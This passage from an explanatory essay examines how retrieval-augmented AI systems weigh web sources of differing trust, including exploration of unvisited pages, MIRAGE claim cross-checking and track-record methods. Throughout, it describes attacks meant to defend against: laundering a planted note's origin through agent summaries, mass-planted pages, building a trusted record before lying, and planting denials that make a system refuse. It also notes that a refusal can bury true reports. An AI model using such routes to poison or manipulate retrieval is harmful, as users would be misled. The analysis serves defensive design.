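The limit also depends on accurate labels. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can disguise where a note came from, for example by getting the agent to summarize it or a trusted tool to repeat it. The false note would then be eligible for the seven trusted places. To prevent this, the system has to record each note's origin when the note arrives and keep that record with every later summary.

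*Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested ranking methods that give demographic groups more balanced exposure. The balance in the answers closely followed the balance in the retrieved documents, which suggests that reserved places would affect what the model writes. However, the method with the most balanced answers had the lowest utility. The study balanced demographic groups rather than sources of different standing, so reserving places for untrusted sources might reduce utility by more or less.

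### Trying unfamiliar pages

An overrated site's errors will come to light as the system uses it, but if an operator underrates a site so much that the system never reads it, nothing will reveal the mistake. This is why the weight for blogs never changed in the health-search experiment. Pooling a small source's record with an average doesn't help either if nobody checks any more of its statements.

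Pandey and colleagues proposed that search engines deliberately show a few pages that no monitored user has visited:

1. Put the unvisited pages that match the query in a pool and shuffle them.
2. Rank the other pages by popularity.
3. Keep the most popular page in first place.
4. For each later place, take the next page from the pool with probability r, and otherwise take the next most popular page.

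"Shuffling a Stacked Deck" recommends setting r, the share of results drawn at random from unvisited pages, to 10%, so a page of ten results contains about one unvisited page. If 100 unvisited pages match a query, each has about a 0.9% chance of appearing in the top ten on a given search and about a 60% chance of appearing at least once over 100 searches.

A 45-day experiment with 962 volunteers tested a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations. One group saw the items ranked by how many "funny" votes they had received. For the other group, the site inserted the items nobody had viewed, in random order, starting at position 21. In the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

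This is a large gain, but readers can tell at once whether a joke is funny. They can't tell from the surveyor's post whether the footbridge is closed, so clicks and votes would be a poor way to learn whether he is reliable.

In simulations of many kinds of web community, filling about 10% of search results with randomly chosen unvisited pages usually raised the average quality of the pages people visited, and it did little harm where it wasn't needed. But the simulations replaced every page that disappeared with one of equal quality, so they didn't account for attackers, who could respond by creating thousands of pages. If 90% of the unvisited pages were planted, about 90% of the randomly chosen ones would be too.

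An AI system can try unfamiliar sources without putting users at risk, as RA-RAG does with its test questions. An operator could also have a system read unfamiliar sites in the background, check what they say against later events, and use them in answers only once they have a record of accuracy. This takes work, and it doesn't help a user whose question today depends on an unfamiliar blog.

In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) paired three retrievers with four language models and tested the resulting 12 systems on seven tasks that drew on a user's past documents. To answer, each system read five documents drawn at random, with better matches more likely to be chosen, instead of always reading the same top five.

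Mildly randomizing the ranking matched or beat keeping it fixed for all 12 systems on a writing task and for eight on a classification task, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Making the ranking almost completely random significantly lowered quality in 21 of the 24 combinations of system and task. Kim and Diaz suggest that mild shuffling sometimes replaced a distracting document with a useful one that the retriever had ranked too low.

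The conditions were favorable because there was no attacker and about 31% of the available documents in the writing task were useful, whereas a random web page is far less likely to help. The models were also small and are now old.

### Comparing statements across documents

A system can also judge the statement itself by comparing it with what other documents contain. *MIRAGE* does this with 20 retrieved passages:

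1. It splits the passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It finds claims from different documents that share most of their words. A language model then labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neither.
3. For up to eight claims, it searches again with added words such as "myth", "correction" and "retraction" to find evidence against them.
4. It scores each claim, mainly by how many others support it, and removes claims that conflict with better-supported ones.
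5. If the remaining claims come from at least two web domains, and contradictions make up no more than 98% of the links between them, the model answers from those claims. Otherwise it ignores all the documents and answers from memory.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average factual accuracy score on four sets of questions that need long answers. The last column, which doesn't depend on the answering model, gives the share of questions that passed step 5.

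| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | With claim checking | Documents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half altered to be false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All altered to be false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

The protection is impressive, but the test favors the method. A model altered each passage separately, so the false versions were unlikely to agree with one another. *MIRAGE* acknowledges that a coordinated falsehood repeated across sources could look trustworthy. GPT-4o-mini also scored 75.9 without any documents, so it could ignore them with little loss of accuracy. It could not answer from memory about a recent event, such as a flood last month.

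The published results don't show what happens to true claims found in only one place, but the formulas give a good idea. Each claim scores

log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × domain trust + 0.3 × relevance

Suppose the surveyor's blog has an ordinary .com address, which gets a domain trust of 0.50, and his post has the maximum relevance of 1. Without support from other claims, his claim scores 0.55. The system looks for the set of claims with the highest total score, adding points when claims support each other and subtracting points when they contradict each other. If nothing contradicts the surveyor's claim, the system keeps it because it adds 0.55 to the total. If two old tourist pages each contradict it with a strength of 0.9, keeping it would also subtract 1.80, so the system drops it.

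The same unsupported claim on a government page would score 0.70 and also be dropped. A lone true claim is therefore at risk mostly because other pages contradict it, and only slightly because its source ranks low. However, if the search returns only the surveyor's blog, step 5 rejects the claim because it comes from a single domain.

The shortcut in step 2 could preserve the surveyor's claim by accident. The system compares two sentences only if they share at least 62% of the words in the shorter one, so it might never compare "The footbridge has been closed since the flood" with "Cross the river here and follow the path to the mill". Both would then reach the model, which might detect the conflict. A planted claim with unusual wording would get through for the same reason.

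A system can avoid some of these errors by tracing a claim back to its primary document. If four blogs cite one walker's visit, the system can count them as a single report. If a news story describes a medical study, the system can read the study. This helps an obscure site that cites good evidence, because the system can assess the evidence without relying on the site's standing.

But a page's links lead only to the evidence its author chose to cite. The CDC's updated summary on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine omits the large Danish study, so a system that follows only that page's links would miss it. The surveyor's post is itself the primary document, so tracing the claim to its source can show that he reported it first-hand, but not that the bridge is closed.

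### Trust by subject and by record

An operator could keep a separate record for each subject, so that a forum's bad advice about mattresses doesn't lower the weight of its reports about footpaths. Each record would contain fewer checked statements, but the operator can pool them with the forum's overall average. For example, a forum might be right 80% of the time overall, and the operator might count that average as ten extra statements. If nine of ten checked statements about footpaths are right, and two of ten about mattresses, the pooled estimates are 85% and 50%. On questions with two possible answers, the footpath reports then get a log-odds weight of 1.73 and the mattress recommendations get zero.

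Short track records are also easy to manufacture. Someone could post a dozen accurate reports about footpaths so that the system gives their reports on that subject more weight, then post a false one.

Language models already limit how much a source's good record in one subject counts in another, but only roughly. In Guan's experiment, the river forecaster's good record helped when he gave a natural explanation for a fever but hardly helped when he blamed spirits. Forecasting river levels is little preparation for diagnosing a fever, so an operator who wants narrower limits would have to set them.

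A source that nobody has checked also needs different treatment from one with a long list of errors. The unchecked source is worth investigating, while the other's errors already justify its low weight. An operator can tell them apart by storing the number of checks beside each reliability estimate.

The Aegis memory labels unknown channels separately from untrusted ones. Under Karunanidhi's stronger weight, the user's own conversations have a similarity head start of 0.156 over unknown notes and 0.544 over untrusted ones. Labeling honest but unchecked channels "unknown" would therefore give their notes a much better chance of outranking those conversations. But the false notes would also outrank the conversations if they carried the same label, because their similarity advantage of 0.32 exceeds the smaller head start.

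Attackers can also abandon a site with a bad record and open a new one, so an unknown source should start with no more weight than the average new source deserves.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models use the past answers of four other AI models, called peers, to learn which to trust. The answering model first read the peers' answers to five earlier questions and named the most reliable peer. It then received the new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary of their records. Separating the steps matters because, in earlier tests, models that saw everything at once mostly ignored the records.

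In the hardest test, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with convincing explanations. On 90 questions from a broad knowledge test, using the peers' track records raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 87.8% to 98.9% and GPT-5.2's from 82.2% to 87.8%.

The gains were smaller when the peers were ordinary models of differing ability, and some results got worse. On 40 science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, a difference of three answers.

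The method is vulnerable to a source that builds a reliable record and then gives wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable peer wrong and an unreliable one right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. The records also came without an answer key, so the model had to judge the old answers from its own knowledge, and it would trust a peer less for being right where the model was mistaken. The method is also harder to apply to web sources, since a surveyor's blog and a county register may never have answered the same five questions.

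### Showing the disagreement

When a system can't tell which of two sources is right, it can report both. An assistant could tell a walker that a two-year-old county page includes a footbridge in a route, but a local surveyor reported last week that a flood had closed it. The walker can see why the newer report might be right and phone the county to check.

Even an unlikely report can be worth mentioning if a false alarm does little harm. Suppose walking to a closed bridge is nine times as much trouble as making a needless phone call. A report of a closure is then worth mentioning if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. The single walker who contradicted the county register had a 17% chance of being right, so the assistant should mention the report even though it is probably wrong.

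An answer that presents the CDC's revised page and the published research as two equal sides can mislead a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism, because it suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. A better answer would show how much independent evidence supports each position. It would give the result of the large studies, then explain that the CDC page now contradicts them and how the page came to be changed.

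A warning may not fully protect the reader. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to trust language models' output too much, so a false claim could gain credibility just by appearing in an answer. An attacker who can't change the answer's conclusion may be satisfied if the claim appears after "some sources report", which Jiao and colleagues' measure would count as a successful attack.

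The system can also decline to answer. *MIRAGE* instructs the model to stop and explain if the remaining claims are insufficient or conflicting. When *MIRAGE* ignores the documents, it instructs the model to acknowledge uncertainty and describe what would be needed to verify the answer. That instruction probably explains why the score rose from 75.9 without documents to 78.0 when every passage was false, since the model used no documents in either case.

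Declining to answer is sensible when a wrong answer could be dangerous, as with a drug dose, but it gives attackers another way to suppress accurate reports. A hotel owner who wants to hide a true report of bedbugs would only have to plant a denial, and the system might then refuse to answer. A bare "I don't know" hides the report as completely as a hard filter would. If the refusal mentions the report and explains that the system couldn't confirm it, the guest can still ask the hotel or check the room.
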